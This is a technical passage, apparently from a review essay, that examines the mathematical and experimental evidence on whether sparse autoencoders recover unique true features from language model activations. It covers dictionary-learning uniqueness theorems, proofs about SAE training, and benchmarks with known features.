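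*Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Schnass, 2014) allows more active atoms, up to the order of 1/μ², where μ is the mutual coherence. It scores a dictionary by summing the k largest absolute dot products between a vector and the atoms, then averaging over the data. The result is only local. The true dictionary, or one very close to it, scores higher than its immediate neighbours, but a quite different dictionary might score higher still. The number of vectors needed grows as m³nk divided by the square of the desired precision. Even before that division, m³nk is about 4 × 10¹⁷ for the same dictionary, some 45 million times as many vectors as Bricken and colleagues had.

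Schnass also shows that random codes aren't enough if the researcher sets k too low. Suppose the true atoms are perpendicular, each vector uses two of them at equal absolute strength, and we score dictionaries on the single largest dot product. Tilting one atom slightly towards another never lowers the score, because each vector still has an untilted active atom that gives the original score. The tilt raises the score when both atoms are active with the same sign. So the true dictionary isn't even a local optimum, although every vector is an exact combination of two of its atoms.

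Hillar and Sommer have a result for random draws too, but the number of samples it requires looks too low for large dictionaries. If both supports and strengths are random, they require (k + 1)/β times (m choose k) samples for a failure probability of β. Their derivation treats every way of dividing the samples among the supports as equally likely, but independent draws do not make these divisions equally likely. Drawing each of T equally likely supports at least once takes about T ln T draws, which exceeds any fixed multiple of T once T is large enough.

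There is also some evidence from real data. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that used a random matrix to compress small patches of natural photographs to half their dimensions, then learned a sparse dictionary from the compressed vectors alone. The atoms looked like noise, but correlating the learned codes with the original patches revealed the striped, edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed photographs. The experiment had recovered the sparse code despite the compression, using far fewer vectors than the theorems require. This supports the view that real data can have an identifiable dictionary, though a dictionary may be easier to identify for photographs than for a language model's activations.

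All the results for random codes avoid the need for an impossibly large sample by making an assumption about how features occur. The simplest models choose the active features at random and give each coefficient a random sign. Features of text don't fit these models, because they cluster by topic, nest inside each other and, in an SAE, never have negative coefficients. The figure of 260 million therefore suggests that identification may be feasible at realistic sample sizes, but doesn't guarantee it for any particular layer.

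### Independence in place of sparsity

Overcomplete independent component analysis (ICA) keeps the model x = Dz but assumes that the entries of the code z are statistically independent instead of sparse.

The covariance of x doesn't determine the atoms. It is a sum with one term per atom, the atom's outer product with itself times the variance of its coefficient, and many dictionaries give the same sum. If the coefficients are Gaussian, the distribution of x gives no further information about the atoms, since a Gaussian distribution with a known mean is fully described by its covariance. For other distributions, higher moments provide more information. The fourth-order cumulants, which are zero for Gaussian variables, add up across independent features to a polynomial Σ κⱼ(dⱼ · t)⁴, where dⱼ is atom j and κⱼ is the fourth cumulant of its coefficient. If there aren't too many terms, there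 is usually only one way to write the polynomial as such a sum of fourth powers, and this gives the atoms.

A classical theorem goes further by using the whole distribution of x. If the coefficients are independent, none is Gaussian and no two atoms are parallel, the distribution determines the dictionary up to order, sign and scale. It also determines the number of atoms, which must be known in advance for the sparse theorems. The independence condition rules out a dictionary with one atom per data point, because its coefficients are mutually exclusive.

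The colours and shapes don't meet this assumption, since an input that is red is never blue, but we can still identify them from the geometry of the planes. ICA can identify features that are active on every input, to which the sparse theorems don't apply. But exact independence is a strong assumption to make about features of text, and the theorem also assumes that we know the distribution perfectly. Knowing an overcomplete D also doesn't determine the code of a particular vector, because infinitely many codes reconstruct it. We need sparsity or some other assumption about which codes are likely to single one out.

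### What the hypothesis now predicts

The theorems suggest a more specific claim than "these activations have a sparse decomposition", which Charge B treats as a claim that can't be false. The specific claim, which can be false, is that a layer has m feature directions, more than its n dimensions, and that each activation vector is a combination of at most k of them, apart from a small error. The features must also occur in enough different combinations that no two always appear together, and their strengths must vary separately. If all these conditions hold and there are enough vectors, every dictionary of m atoms that fits the vectors as sparsely and accurately has the same atoms.

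Two dictionaries with different atoms would contradict the claim if both had m atoms, at most k active on each vector, and errors below the threshold. Under the claim, both would have to match the true dictionary closely, and therefore each other. Such a pair would mean that no dictionary of that size and sparsity generated the activations in the way the claim describes. The layer could still hold more features than dimensions, but the features might nest, have strengths that rise and fall together, or differ in number from m.

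The claim would also be false if no dictionary of m atoms could bring the error below the threshold with k active. Gao and colleagues found that some error remains however many atoms they add, which may be a sign of this, although noise in the activations would also explain it. We can't yet use the other test at the errors SAEs usually leave, because two SAEs that each miss 20% of the variance could disagree on every atom without contradicting any of the three theorems.

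## What is proved about sparse autoencoders

Even if only one dictionary fits the activation vectors, training may not find it. The uniqueness theorems compare dictionaries that already fit and don't cover how to find one. An SAE also has to compute its codes with a weak encoder. Most existing proofs about SAEs assume either that one feature is active at a time or that reconstruction is almost perfect, and probably neither holds for language model activations.

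### Guarantees for older algorithms

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) proved exact recovery for dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions, n. Such a dictionary is invertible, so if we write the activation vectors and their codes as two matrices with one column per input, the rows of both matrices span the same space. When the codes are random, with at most about √n active atoms each, each of the sparsest vectors in that space holds the coefficients of a single atom, and linear programming can find them. The method requires an invertible dictionary, so it can't handle superposition, where there are more atoms than dimensions.

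Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014) gave an algorithm for learning overcomplete dictionaries that have low coherence, provided k is below about √n. It doesn't need a good starting point. Two vectors with a large dot product probably share an atom, so the algorithm uses such pairs to group vectors and estimates an atom from each group. This works if features are active nearly independently. In text, two vectors could also have a large dot product because their passages share a topic, and therefore dozens of features.

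Other guarantees, including Schnass's 2014 result, are local. Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2015), in *Sparse and spurious*, proved that the squared error plus an L1 penalty has a local minimum near the true dictionary, even with some noise and outliers. Training that starts close enough to the true dictionary could therefore settle near it, but a random start could end somewhere else. Their analysis also assumes that every vector gets the best possible code for each dictionary, whereas an SAE uses the code its encoder returns.

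### One active feature at a time

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE with no biases, no sparsity penalty, and the same weights W in the encoder and decoder. Its latents are the positive part of Wx, and its reconstruction is Wᵀ times the latents. The activation vectors are x = Dz, with m features, each independently active with probability p. Recovery means that the latents equal z on every input, apart from their order and any unused latents.

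Suppose W is the transpose of D, so that each latent measures the input along one feature's direction. If only feature i is active, its latent equals its strength zᵢ. Every other latent equals zᵢ times the cosine between its direction and feature i's, or zero if that cosine is negative. So if no two directions have a positive cosine, the code is exact and the error is zero. As p approaches zero, almost every nonzero input has a single active feature, and Cui and colleagues conclude that this SAE is optimal.

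This limit is much stricter than it sounds. If a layer has 24,576 features and 32 are active on average, each one is active on only 0.13% of inputs. But if they are independent, the chance that an input has at most one active feature is about 4 in 10 trillion. The condition on cosines is also restrictive, because n dimensions can hold at most 2n directions with no positive cosine between any two, or 1,536 features in 768 dimensions. Cui and colleagues ran a synthetic test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, which broke this condition. An SAE that keeps only its largest latent doesn't need the cosine condition, since a feature that is active alone always has its largest dot product with its own direction.

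Cui and colleagues also claim that the solution is unique when the SAE has exactly m latents. This appears to be false. Take three directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ at 120° to each other in a plane, which add up to zero, and let the SAE's weights be −√2d₁, −√2d₂ and −√2d₃. On the input d₁, the first latent is off and the other two both equal √2/2, so the reconstruction is −(d₂ + d₃), which equals d₁. By symmetry, the SAE also reconstructs d₂ and d₃ exactly, so the error is zero even though each latent responds to two of the three features.

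Cui and colleagues' uniqueness proof works through only the case of two perpendicular directions. The rival SAE matches the true solution exactly only in the limit that the theorem takes, because it does worse when two features are active at strength 1. A sparsity penalty would also break the tie, because the rival SAE uses two latents for every feature.

Cui and colleagues claim that W = Dᵀ is still optimal for less sparse features if the directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. They give two examples of the codes that this SAE returns.

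| Directions | True strengths | SAE's latents | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on its own axis, two opposite on another | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0% |
| Three at 120° in a plane | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 | 25% |

They call the first failure shrinking and the second vanishing. In the first example, x depends only on the difference between the two opposite features, so no method could recover strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 from it. In the second, adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves x unchanged, so the true strengths can't be recovered there either. The encoder also misses (0.4, 0.2, 0), an exact code for this x that a stronger encoder would find.

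The optimality claim also looks wrong for the 120° case. W = Dᵀ reconstructs only half of an input with two active features, so if every active feature has strength 1 and p is ½, making all the weights about 10% longer lowers the loss by a fifth. The proof shows that the errors average to zero, which does not guarantee a minimum. The longer weights still point along the true directions, so this affects the sizes of the latents but not the general point about shrinking.

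Cui and colleagues propose a remedy that aims to bring the SAE's loss closer to the error in the code. If the code is wrong by r, the SAE with W = Dᵀ has a loss of ‖Dr‖², whereas a loss measured on the true features would be ‖r‖². They multiply each coordinate of the reconstruction error by a weight, with smaller weights for coordinates that mix more features. Nobody knows the mixing in a real network, so they use variance as a stand-in.

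They tested this on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with an automatic interpretability score. One language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active. The weighted loss raised the accuracy of these predictions by an average of 3.8 percentage points across Pythia's 12 layers. This gain is useful, but it doesn't show that the SAE recovered more true features. If Dr is zero, as in the first example above, no choice of weights can make the error visible.

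### Zero error with the wrong latents

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) let the encoder and decoder have different weights. Their framework also covers transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. They approximate the loss by summing the errors on inputs with only one active feature. This approximation requires p to be at most 1/m, so that on average at most one feature is active per input. At p = 1/m, their bound on the approximation's error is as large as the largest possible loss, so the approximation is informative only for even sparser features.

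Under this approximation, the loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs each feature's direction individually. When there are more latents than features, many different sets of weights can do this. Tang and colleagues show an example with four features where the SAE has almost no error, yet none of its latents aligns with any of the features.

Such solutions need at least two active latents for a single feature. If the SAE may use only one latent, its reconstruction of a feature's direction is a multiple of one atom, so zero error requires that atom to point in the feature's direction. The ambiguity therefore comes from allowing the SAE more active latents than the input has active features. This could easily happen in practice, because researchers choose k, the number of active latents, without knowing how many features are active.

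Tang and colleagues also look at where training might get stuck. If we fix which latents respond to which features, the reconstruction is linear in either the encoder's or the decoder's weights when the other set is held constant. The squared error is therefore convex in each set of weights separately, but not in both together. Training can reach a point where changing either set alone brings no improvement, even though a better solution exists.

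Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features and two latents. The first latent responds equally to both features, and its output points halfway between them. The second latent is never active. The reconstruction error for each input is half its squared length, for a total loss of 1, and the gradient is zero. They treat this as a trap that produces polysemantic latents, but the loss is due to the dead latent, since it would also be 1 if the first latent responded to only one feature while the second stayed dead. This fits the common practice of restarting dead latents during training, which lowered the final loss in their test on the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

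They prove that bad stopping points like this exist for every grouping of features that an encoder can produce, as long as each feature activates one latent and at least one latent responds to two or more features. There are therefore many such points, but the proof doesn't show how often training ends at one. Some of them may be saddle points, which gradient descent usually escapes.

The same framework offers an explanation of feature absorption, where a latent for "dog" stays off for border collies because another latent represents that breed. Tang and colleagues prove that if an encoder can produce a latent for all the breeds together, another encoder can produce one that omits a breed, plus a separate latent for the omitted breed. This shows that absorption is possible, but not that training favors it. Their definition of "dog" is also in tension with their approximate loss, which counts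 only features that occur alone. They define "dog" as active exactly when one of its breeds is, so neither "dog" nor any breed ever occurs alone.

Tang and colleagues tested several kinds of SAE on artificial data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature was active on 1% of inputs, so about ten were active at a time, ten times as many as their approximation allows. SAEs with 16,000 latents that kept only the k largest activations matched 85% of the features with a cosine above 0.95, while SAEs with an L1 penalty matched none. The L1 SAEs' best cosine with each feature averaged 0.21, slightly above the roughly 0.15 expected from 16,000 random directions. These figures compare the features with the encoder's weights rather than the atoms, so they may understate what the L1 SAEs learned.

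Adding a penalty that pulled some latents towards feature directions known in advance raised the 84.9% to 87.6%, counting only the features the penalty didn't use. The better SAEs found most features even though bad solutions existed, but this was a fairly easy case, with only 1.3 features per dimension.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a guarantee for a training method, which is closer to what practitioners need than a description of the best weights. The method, Group Bias Adaptation, controls how often each latent is active by adjusting the constant that the encoder adds to it. It recovers all the features if the activation vectors come from the paper's statistical model, in which each vector is a sparse mixture of features. In experiments on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, it also learned more consistent features than competing methods. The proof is a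 good reason to use this method if activations are sparse mixtures of features, but it provides no evidence that they are because it assumes this from the start.

### Identifiability as agreement between runs

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines identifiability as agreement between training runs, since nobody knows a language model's true features. Suppose we train an SAE twice, separately, on unlimited data from the same distribution. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, after reordering the latents and flipping signs, the two dictionaries are close and the two codes are close on almost every input.

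If both runs had found the true features, they would agree, so disagreement means at least one failed. Agreement is weaker evidence that they succeeded, since both could have learned "red circle" instead of "red" and "circle".

The definition treats atoms and codes separately because two SAEs with identical atoms can return different codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs equally well with different supports. In their dictionary, all the atoms lie in one k-dimensional subspace. The first k atoms are perpendicular to each other, and two extra atoms lie in the plane spanned by the last two of these k. Every reconstruction then has one code that uses the first k atoms and another that replaces the last two with the extra pair. This is the same ambiguity as for the point (2,1) in the plane, with k − 2 more dimensions.

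However, such a dictionary can reconstruct only vectors near a k-dimensional subspace. With k = 40, it would reconstruct 768-dimensional activations badly unless they lay near a 40-dimensional subspace. The theorem therefore shows that stable atoms don't guarantee stable codes, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs have unstable codes.

Nelson and colleagues exclude dictionaries like this with a weaker form of restricted isometry. There are far too many sets of 2k atoms to check, so their version requires the inequality only for codes over the combined supports of two randomly chosen inputs. Like Garfinkle and Hillar's condition on supports, it places no requirement on combinations that never occur.

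Their main theorem is about two SAEs that each reconstruct almost every input to within a distance ε. Both must satisfy the approximate restricted isometry with δ below 1, and both must meet these conditions:

- For each atom, some pairs of inputs have that atom and no other in common. For any two atoms, some pairs of inputs have one atom each and share none.
- For every support that occurs, the k strengths vary enough to fill some region of k-dimensional space.
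- Each code is the most accurate one possible for its support.

If the activations are also bounded in length and ε is small enough, the atoms and codes of the two SAEs approximately match, up to order and sign. The differences shrink to zero as ε does.

The proof resembles the geometric argument for colours and shapes. Restricted isometry keeps the subspaces of different supports apart. When many varied inputs have the same support in the first SAE, some support in the second SAE must span nearly the same subspace. So if two supports in the first SAE share one atom, the corresponding supports in the second also share one atom, and the two shared atoms are nearly parallel. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues translated the proof into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and found that their original condition on strengths was too weak, so the condition above is the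 corrected version.

Nested features violate the first condition. If "Quebec French" is never active without "French", no two inputs have only "Quebec French" in common. But the condition applies to the SAE's latents, not to the network's features, so an SAE that used one latent for "French of the Quebec kind" could satisfy it. The theorem would then predict that separate runs agree on this composed atom. The condition on strengths fails for features that are only on or off. The third condition isn't guaranteed, because an SAE's encoder usually returns a less accurate code than the best one for the same support.

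The biggest obstacle to applying the theorem to real SAEs is their reconstruction error. For the SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained, with 4,096 latents and k = 40, their formula requires ε to be less than one part in 10³⁹⁰⁰ of the length of the longest activation vector. On language model activations scaled to length one, these SAEs left a squared error of 0.15 to 0.18. The bound is so small because the proof uses the same kind of pigeonhole step as Garfinkle and Hillar's. The theorem gives a good reason to expect agreement as reconstruction becomes perfect, but it can't predict how much two real SAEs will agree.

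### Measured agreement

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a standard SAE that keeps the k largest latents. They first allowed negative coefficients, keeping the k largest in absolute value, so that one atom can represent a variable that takes both signs. They then added a penalty for overlap between atoms that are active together. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that revises its code five times.

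The penalty is based on an average over the 80 atoms with the largest coefficients before the encoder discards any. The quantity averaged is the sum of an atom's squared cosines with the other 79. For random atoms in 768 dimensions, the average is about 0.10. On Pythia-160M, it was 0.18 for the standard SAE, and the penalty reduced it to 0.11 in an SAE that allowed negative coefficients. Atoms that are active together are therefore mostly close to perpendicular. But restricted isometry depends on the worst case. If two of the 80 atoms were identical, the condition would fail completely, although the average would rise by only 0.025.

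To measure agreement, they trained SAEs from different random starts and paired their atoms by cosine similarity. The next table gives the average cosine between paired atoms and the overlap between supports, which is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. The last column gives results with the same learned atoms but with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard solver, in place of the encoder.

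| Data and SAE | Squared error | Cosine of atoms | Overlap of supports | Overlap with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, standard | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Synthetic, negative coefficients | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic, with penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic, penalty and five steps | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M, standard | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
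| Pythia-160M, negative coefficients | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M, with penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M, penalty and five steps | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

The synthetic data came from 4,096 random atoms with positive and negative coefficients. This puts the standard SAE at an unfair disadvantage, because it would need 8,192 latents to represent both signs. With negative coefficients allowed, the atoms were stable but the SAE's supports were not. The solver recovered much more consistent supports from the same atoms, so the encoder caused the instability, and the five-step encoder removed it.

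Shi and colleagues describe why a one-step encoder might have difficulty recovering active features. In theoretical models, recovering every combination of k active features with one linear map requires a width that grows almost as fast as k², while sparse optimisation needs a width of only about k times a logarithm. An SAE's one-step encoder falls between these two methods.

The encoder can also affect which atoms an SAE learns. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on MNIST images of handwritten digits, comparing one-step encoders with a sequential encoder, which selects an atom, subtracts its contribution and then selects the next. The sequential SAE learned atoms that overlapped more, but the atoms it selected for any one image overlapped less. Its reconstruction also kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the one-step SAEs levelled off.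 So if a network's features overlap strongly, a one-step SAE may favour a different dictionary, even if it trains perfectly.

The results on Pythia-160M differ from the synthetic ones. Allowing negative coefficients still raised the number of latents shared by two runs from about 23 of 40 to about 31. But adding the penalty reduced the agreement between the SAEs' own codes, even though it improved the agreement between the solver's codes. The five-step encoder had the lowest error and the least agreement. On DINOv2, a vision model, the penalty increased the overlap of supports from 0.524 to 0.585, and the five-step encoder again had the lowest error and the least agreement.

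On Pythia-160M, the five-step SAE had lower error and less overlap between active atoms than the standard SAE, but its runs agreed less with each other. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the errors are far above its limit. Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to optimisation, meaning that training ends at different solutions. This is plausible given how well the same SAE did on synthetic data, but the activations could also have several dictionaries that fit about equally well. These measurements can't distinguish between the two explanations.

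The disagreement may not matter for some purposes. When Nelson and colleagues tested how well the latents predicted known concepts, all four kinds of SAE scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

### From the world's variables to sparse codes

Agreement between runs would not settle charge C, because both SAEs could have found structure that the network doesn't use. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument that could answer both charges B and C. It starts from hidden variables in the world, such as whether a picture contains an elephant. These variables produce the data, and the network turns the data into activation vectors.

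Identifiability theory implies that a network trained to classify its inputs represents the hidden variables up to a linear map, so its representation is x = Dz, where z contains the hidden variables. Because few of these variables are active at once, sparse coding can then recover z from x. Klindt and colleagues then measure how interpretable the recovered codes are, since nobody knows the hidden variables.

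The first step assumes that the map from hidden variables to activations is invertible. But if there are more variables than dimensions, a linear map sends some nonzero combinations of them to zero, so it can't be invertible on all values. It can still be one-to-one on k-sparse codes, exactly when the spark of D exceeds 2k, but this condition already makes codes unique for known directions. So the first step has to assume part of what the second step is supposed to establish. Finding the directions would still require one of the theorems on unknown dictionaries, with its conditions on supports and strengths.

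The first step also assumes that the network has reached the global optimum and that every hidden variable matters for its task. Predicting the next token is a classification task, so language models fit these assumptions better than one might expect. But no real training run is known to reach the global optimum, and a layer of limited width is unlikely to keep variables that barely affect the predictions.

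To test linearity, Klindt and colleagues added an image model's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball. The sum closely resembled the activations for a picture showing both, which they offer as evidence for linearity. They report the same pattern in ten more examples, compared with a baseline, but not in the raw pixels. However, they measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so a network that averaged the two objects' activations would have scored just as well. Additivity also doesn't require the variables to be sparse.

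Even a perfectly linear map wouldn't determine which variables the network uses. In the animal-drawing network, the activations are linear in furriness, size and the other numbers. They are also linear in a set of on-off variables, one for each kind of animal, because a dictionary with one atom per animal reproduces every activation exactly. Klindt and colleagues assume that one set of variables is the true one, so we can't use their argument to determine whether the network computes with "giraffe" or with furriness and size.

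## Experiments where the true features are known

Nobody can check whether an SAE trained on a language model found the right directions, but researchers who generate the features themselves can compare them with the SAE's atoms. They can also calculate the loss the SAE would have had with the true atoms. If that loss is lower than the trained SAE's, training failed to reach the true atoms, and if it is higher, even perfect training would have missed them.

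### Superposition as the ground truth of a network

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass a list of m feature values through a layer of n dimensions and then restore it. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list f by a matrix W to get the activation vector x = Wf, and its output is

ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where ReLU sets negative entries to zero and b is a list of learned constants. The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance that the experimenters choose. Column i of W is the direction of feature i.

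Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent 20 features in 5 dimensions. When every feature was always active, the networks represented only the five most important ones. As the features became rarer, the networks represented more than five, using overlapping directions. Networks without the ReLU never did this, however rare the features were.

A calculation with one dimension and two equally important features, each active with probability p, shows why. A network can keep one feature and always output the average of the other, which gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can store both with opposite signs, as in the earlier example of two on-off features, which gives a loss of p²/3. Sharing the dimension is better when p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.1 it lowers the loss from 0.031 to 0.003. Elhage and colleagues found a sharp switch between these arrangements in their calculations and in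 trained networks.

They say that superposition is the "ground truth" of these networks and not just a useful interpretation after the fact. This seems right, because none of the three charges applies. The directions are the columns of W, so nobody has to fit a dictionary to the activations or choose between rival dictionaries. The network also computes with these directions. Its output for feature i is the dot product of x with column i, plus a constant, with negative results set to zero.

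So ordinary training can make the superposition hypothesis true of a network, but this doesn't show that it is true of any particular language model. The experimenters supplied sparse features and a loss with a separate term for each feature, whereas a language model's loss only measures its predictions of the next token. When the features were dense, the same networks had no superposition. Elhage and colleagues write that it's "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

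### The first recovery tests

In the toy networks, W gives the feature directions, but an SAE has only the activation vectors. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), by researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, tested whether an SAE can recover the directions from those vectors alone. They drew twice as many random feature directions as dimensions and added a few at a time to make artificial activation vectors. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. To score recovery, they took each true feature's largest cosine similarity with any learned atom and averaged over the features.

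SAEs with an L1 penalty recovered nearly all the features. This surprised the researchers, who had thought an SAE might reconstruct the vectors well using other atoms. That happened when the penalty was too weak, but penalties spanning a range of almost a factor of ten worked.

Dictionaries with up to eight times as many atoms as there were true features still recovered almost all of those features. This is better than Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem guarantees, since the theorem gives no guarantee once another dictionary has twice as many atoms as the true one. However, atoms that match no feature don't affect the score, so a dictionary can score close to 1 even if most of its atoms are spurious.

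Other researchers have since reproduced the results on artificial data. The SAEs behaved differently enough on a small language model that Conjecture's researchers wanted more experiments before drawing conclusions.

### SAEs that learn combinations

A composed atom such as "red triangle" lowers the L1 norm, so an SAE might learn it instead of "red" and "triangle". One group of researchers tested this with four features (m = 4), two colours and two shapes, with one colour and one shape active on each input (k = 2). They trained a toy network like those of Elhage and colleagues, with a two-dimensional layer (n = 2). The network represented the two colours as opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes as opposite directions along the other. They then trained SAEs on the network's activation vectors and compared the atoms with these four directions.

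When the colour and the shape always had the same strength, the SAEs mostly learned diagonal atoms, each a colour plus a shape. Only one of five SAEs found any true directions. The researchers then drew the two strengths independently, and to their surprise the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly.

A commenter argued that this was a success for the SAEs. The plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and the commenter said the activation vectors contain no information about which pair the researchers had chosen. This is correct when the strengths are equal, because four features on the diagonals, one active at a time, would produce the same vectors.

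The comment is too strong if the strengths are independent. The vectors then fill a square whose sides are parallel to the true axes, so independent component analysis could find those axes. Counting active atoms can't identify them, because any pair of perpendicular axes reconstructs almost every point with two active atoms. The sparse uniqueness theorems don't apply here because they require different supports to span different planes, and a two-dimensional layer has only one plane.

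The L1 penalty favours the wrong axes. If the colour has strength a and the shape has strength b, the L1 norm is a + b with the true atoms and √2 times the larger of a and b with the diagonal atoms. The table gives the average norms for strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last two rows are for a version of the experiment in which some inputs had only a colour or only a shape.

| Strengths | Inputs with one feature | L1 with true atoms | L1 with composed atoms |
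|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Independent | 0% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Independent | 50% | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Independent | 75% | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Both sets of atoms can reconstruct every vector exactly, so their losses differ only in the L1 norm. In the first two rows, the composed atoms give a lower loss than the true atoms, so an SAE that learns them hasn't failed to train. In the last two rows, the true atoms give the lower loss, provided that the network still places the features along two axes at equal length. SAEs found the true atoms more often in these cases, but no learning rate or penalty made them do so reliably, and the runs that missed them are training failures. Another commenter suspected that SAEs are more likely to get stuck when there are so few dimensions. If so, such failures might be rarer in larger layers.

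### The wrong number of active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that an SAE with the wrong number of active latents can fail to recover the true features even without superposition. They used m = 50 perpendicular features in n = 100 dimensions, so overlap between features can't explain a failure. The features were correlated, and an average of k = 11 were active. They measured recovery by the cosines between atoms and features. SAEs with 11 active latents learned the features exactly. With 18, many atoms were correct but others were mixtures of features, and with 5 every atom was affected.

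A smaller experiment shows how the mixing depends on correlations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. They started an SAE at the true atoms but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. The atoms of four features tilted towards the fifth if it tended to occur with them, and away from it if it tended not to. The atoms did not mix when the features were uncorrelated.

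This happens because the true atoms reconstruct badly when the SAE has to leave out active features. In the larger experiment with 5 active latents, the true atoms had a squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the learned mixtures. Researchers often choose between dictionaries by comparing their error at the same L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct one.

Schnass showed, for a different score, that the true dictionary isn't even a local optimum if the researcher sets k too low, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove the same for an SAE's squared error. Their proof is for perpendicular features and a simplified SAE, with the same weights in the encoder and decoder and no added constants. Suppose features i and j are active with strengths a and b, and the SAE keeps i but drops j. Tilting atom i slightly towards feature j, by an amount ε, changes the error from b² to

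(b − εa)²/(1 + ε²).

As the tilt ε increases from zero, this error initially falls at a rate of 2ab. On other inputs, the tilt adds an error at most proportional to ε², so a small enough tilt always lowers the average loss.

The proof doesn't fully match the experiments. It predicts a tilt towards any feature that the SAE drops, but the trained SAEs didn't mix uncorrelated features and tilted away from negatively correlated ones. This is probably because the trained SAEs add a learned constant to the reconstruction. The constant can supply the average of whatever the SAE drops, so mixing helps only when features are correlated.

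Training can also fail on the same data even when the final number of active latents is correct. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with 2 active latents and gradually raised the number to 11, many atoms remained wrong. Starting at 20 and lowering the number to 11 gave the correct features. The SAE that started too low had probably settled in a local minimum.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the number of active latents, without knowing the features, by minimising the average absolute cosine between atoms. In an overcomplete test with 50 features in 40 dimensions, this average was lowest at roughly the true number of active features. On Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, the number chosen this way matched the one that gave the best results at detecting known concepts. They conclude that most SAEs in use have too few active latents.

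### A larger benchmark with nested features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates data closer in size to a language model's activations, with m = 16,384 features in n = 768 dimensions and an average of k = 34 active. It arranges 10,880 of the features in trees, the way "golden retriever" is under "dog" and "dog" is under "animal". A feature lower in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real SAEs to have fewer latents than the model has features.

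Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score the atoms by pairing each one with a different true feature and averaging the absolute cosines. Shi and colleagues report averages from 0.56 to 0.79 for the SAEs in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which uses the same data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score the codes with F1, which is high only if a latent is active for most occurrences of its feature and has few false alarms. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, and classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974. The classifiers' score shows that the activations contain the information about when each feature is active, but not that the activations determine the features without labels.

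SAEs that select atoms one after another, like the sequential encoder that Costa and colleagues tested, explained the most variance but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the layer from 1,536 dimensions to 256, these SAEs explained more of the variance and recovered the features less well.

The limit for isotropic vectors suggests why. By the union bound, a dictionary with 4,096 atoms and the 25 active latents used in this test can explain at most about 22% of a typical isotropic vector in 1,536 dimensions, 40% in 768 and 80% in 256. The benchmark's vectors aren't isotropic, but they are still easier to fit with atoms that aren't the features when the layer is smaller.

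Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs, since the features are linear by construction. This is only partly convincing, because a dictionary of 4,096 atoms can't contain all 16,384 features, and mixing features can therefore lower its error however well it is trained. They accept this, but regard it as part of the problem a better SAE should solve.

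The nested features also violate a condition for uniqueness. As with "Quebec French" and "French", the data determine the direction of "golden retriever" only up to adding a multiple of "dog" (within limits if coefficients can't be negative). The same is true of all 10,752 features below the top of a tree, about two-thirds of the total. An SAE that learned "golden retriever plus some dog" would score lower even though its atom fits the data as well as the true one. Changing the depth of the trees didn't change which SAEs did best, but that doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from nesting.

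When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features' strengths more variable, the atoms of every type of SAE matched the true directions better. This agrees with the uniqueness theorems, which require strengths to vary. However, the codes became less accurate, because weak activations are hard to distinguish from interference.

Researchers can also use known features to check the tests they run on language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* compares 35 trained SAEs with an "oracle" that has 4,096 of the true directions and their exact coefficients. One test measures whether deleting a few latents removes a misleading correlation from a classifier. Shi and colleagues report that 11 of the 35 SAEs outscored the oracle on this test, so a high score is poor evidence that an SAE has recovered the true features.

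### What better training can fix

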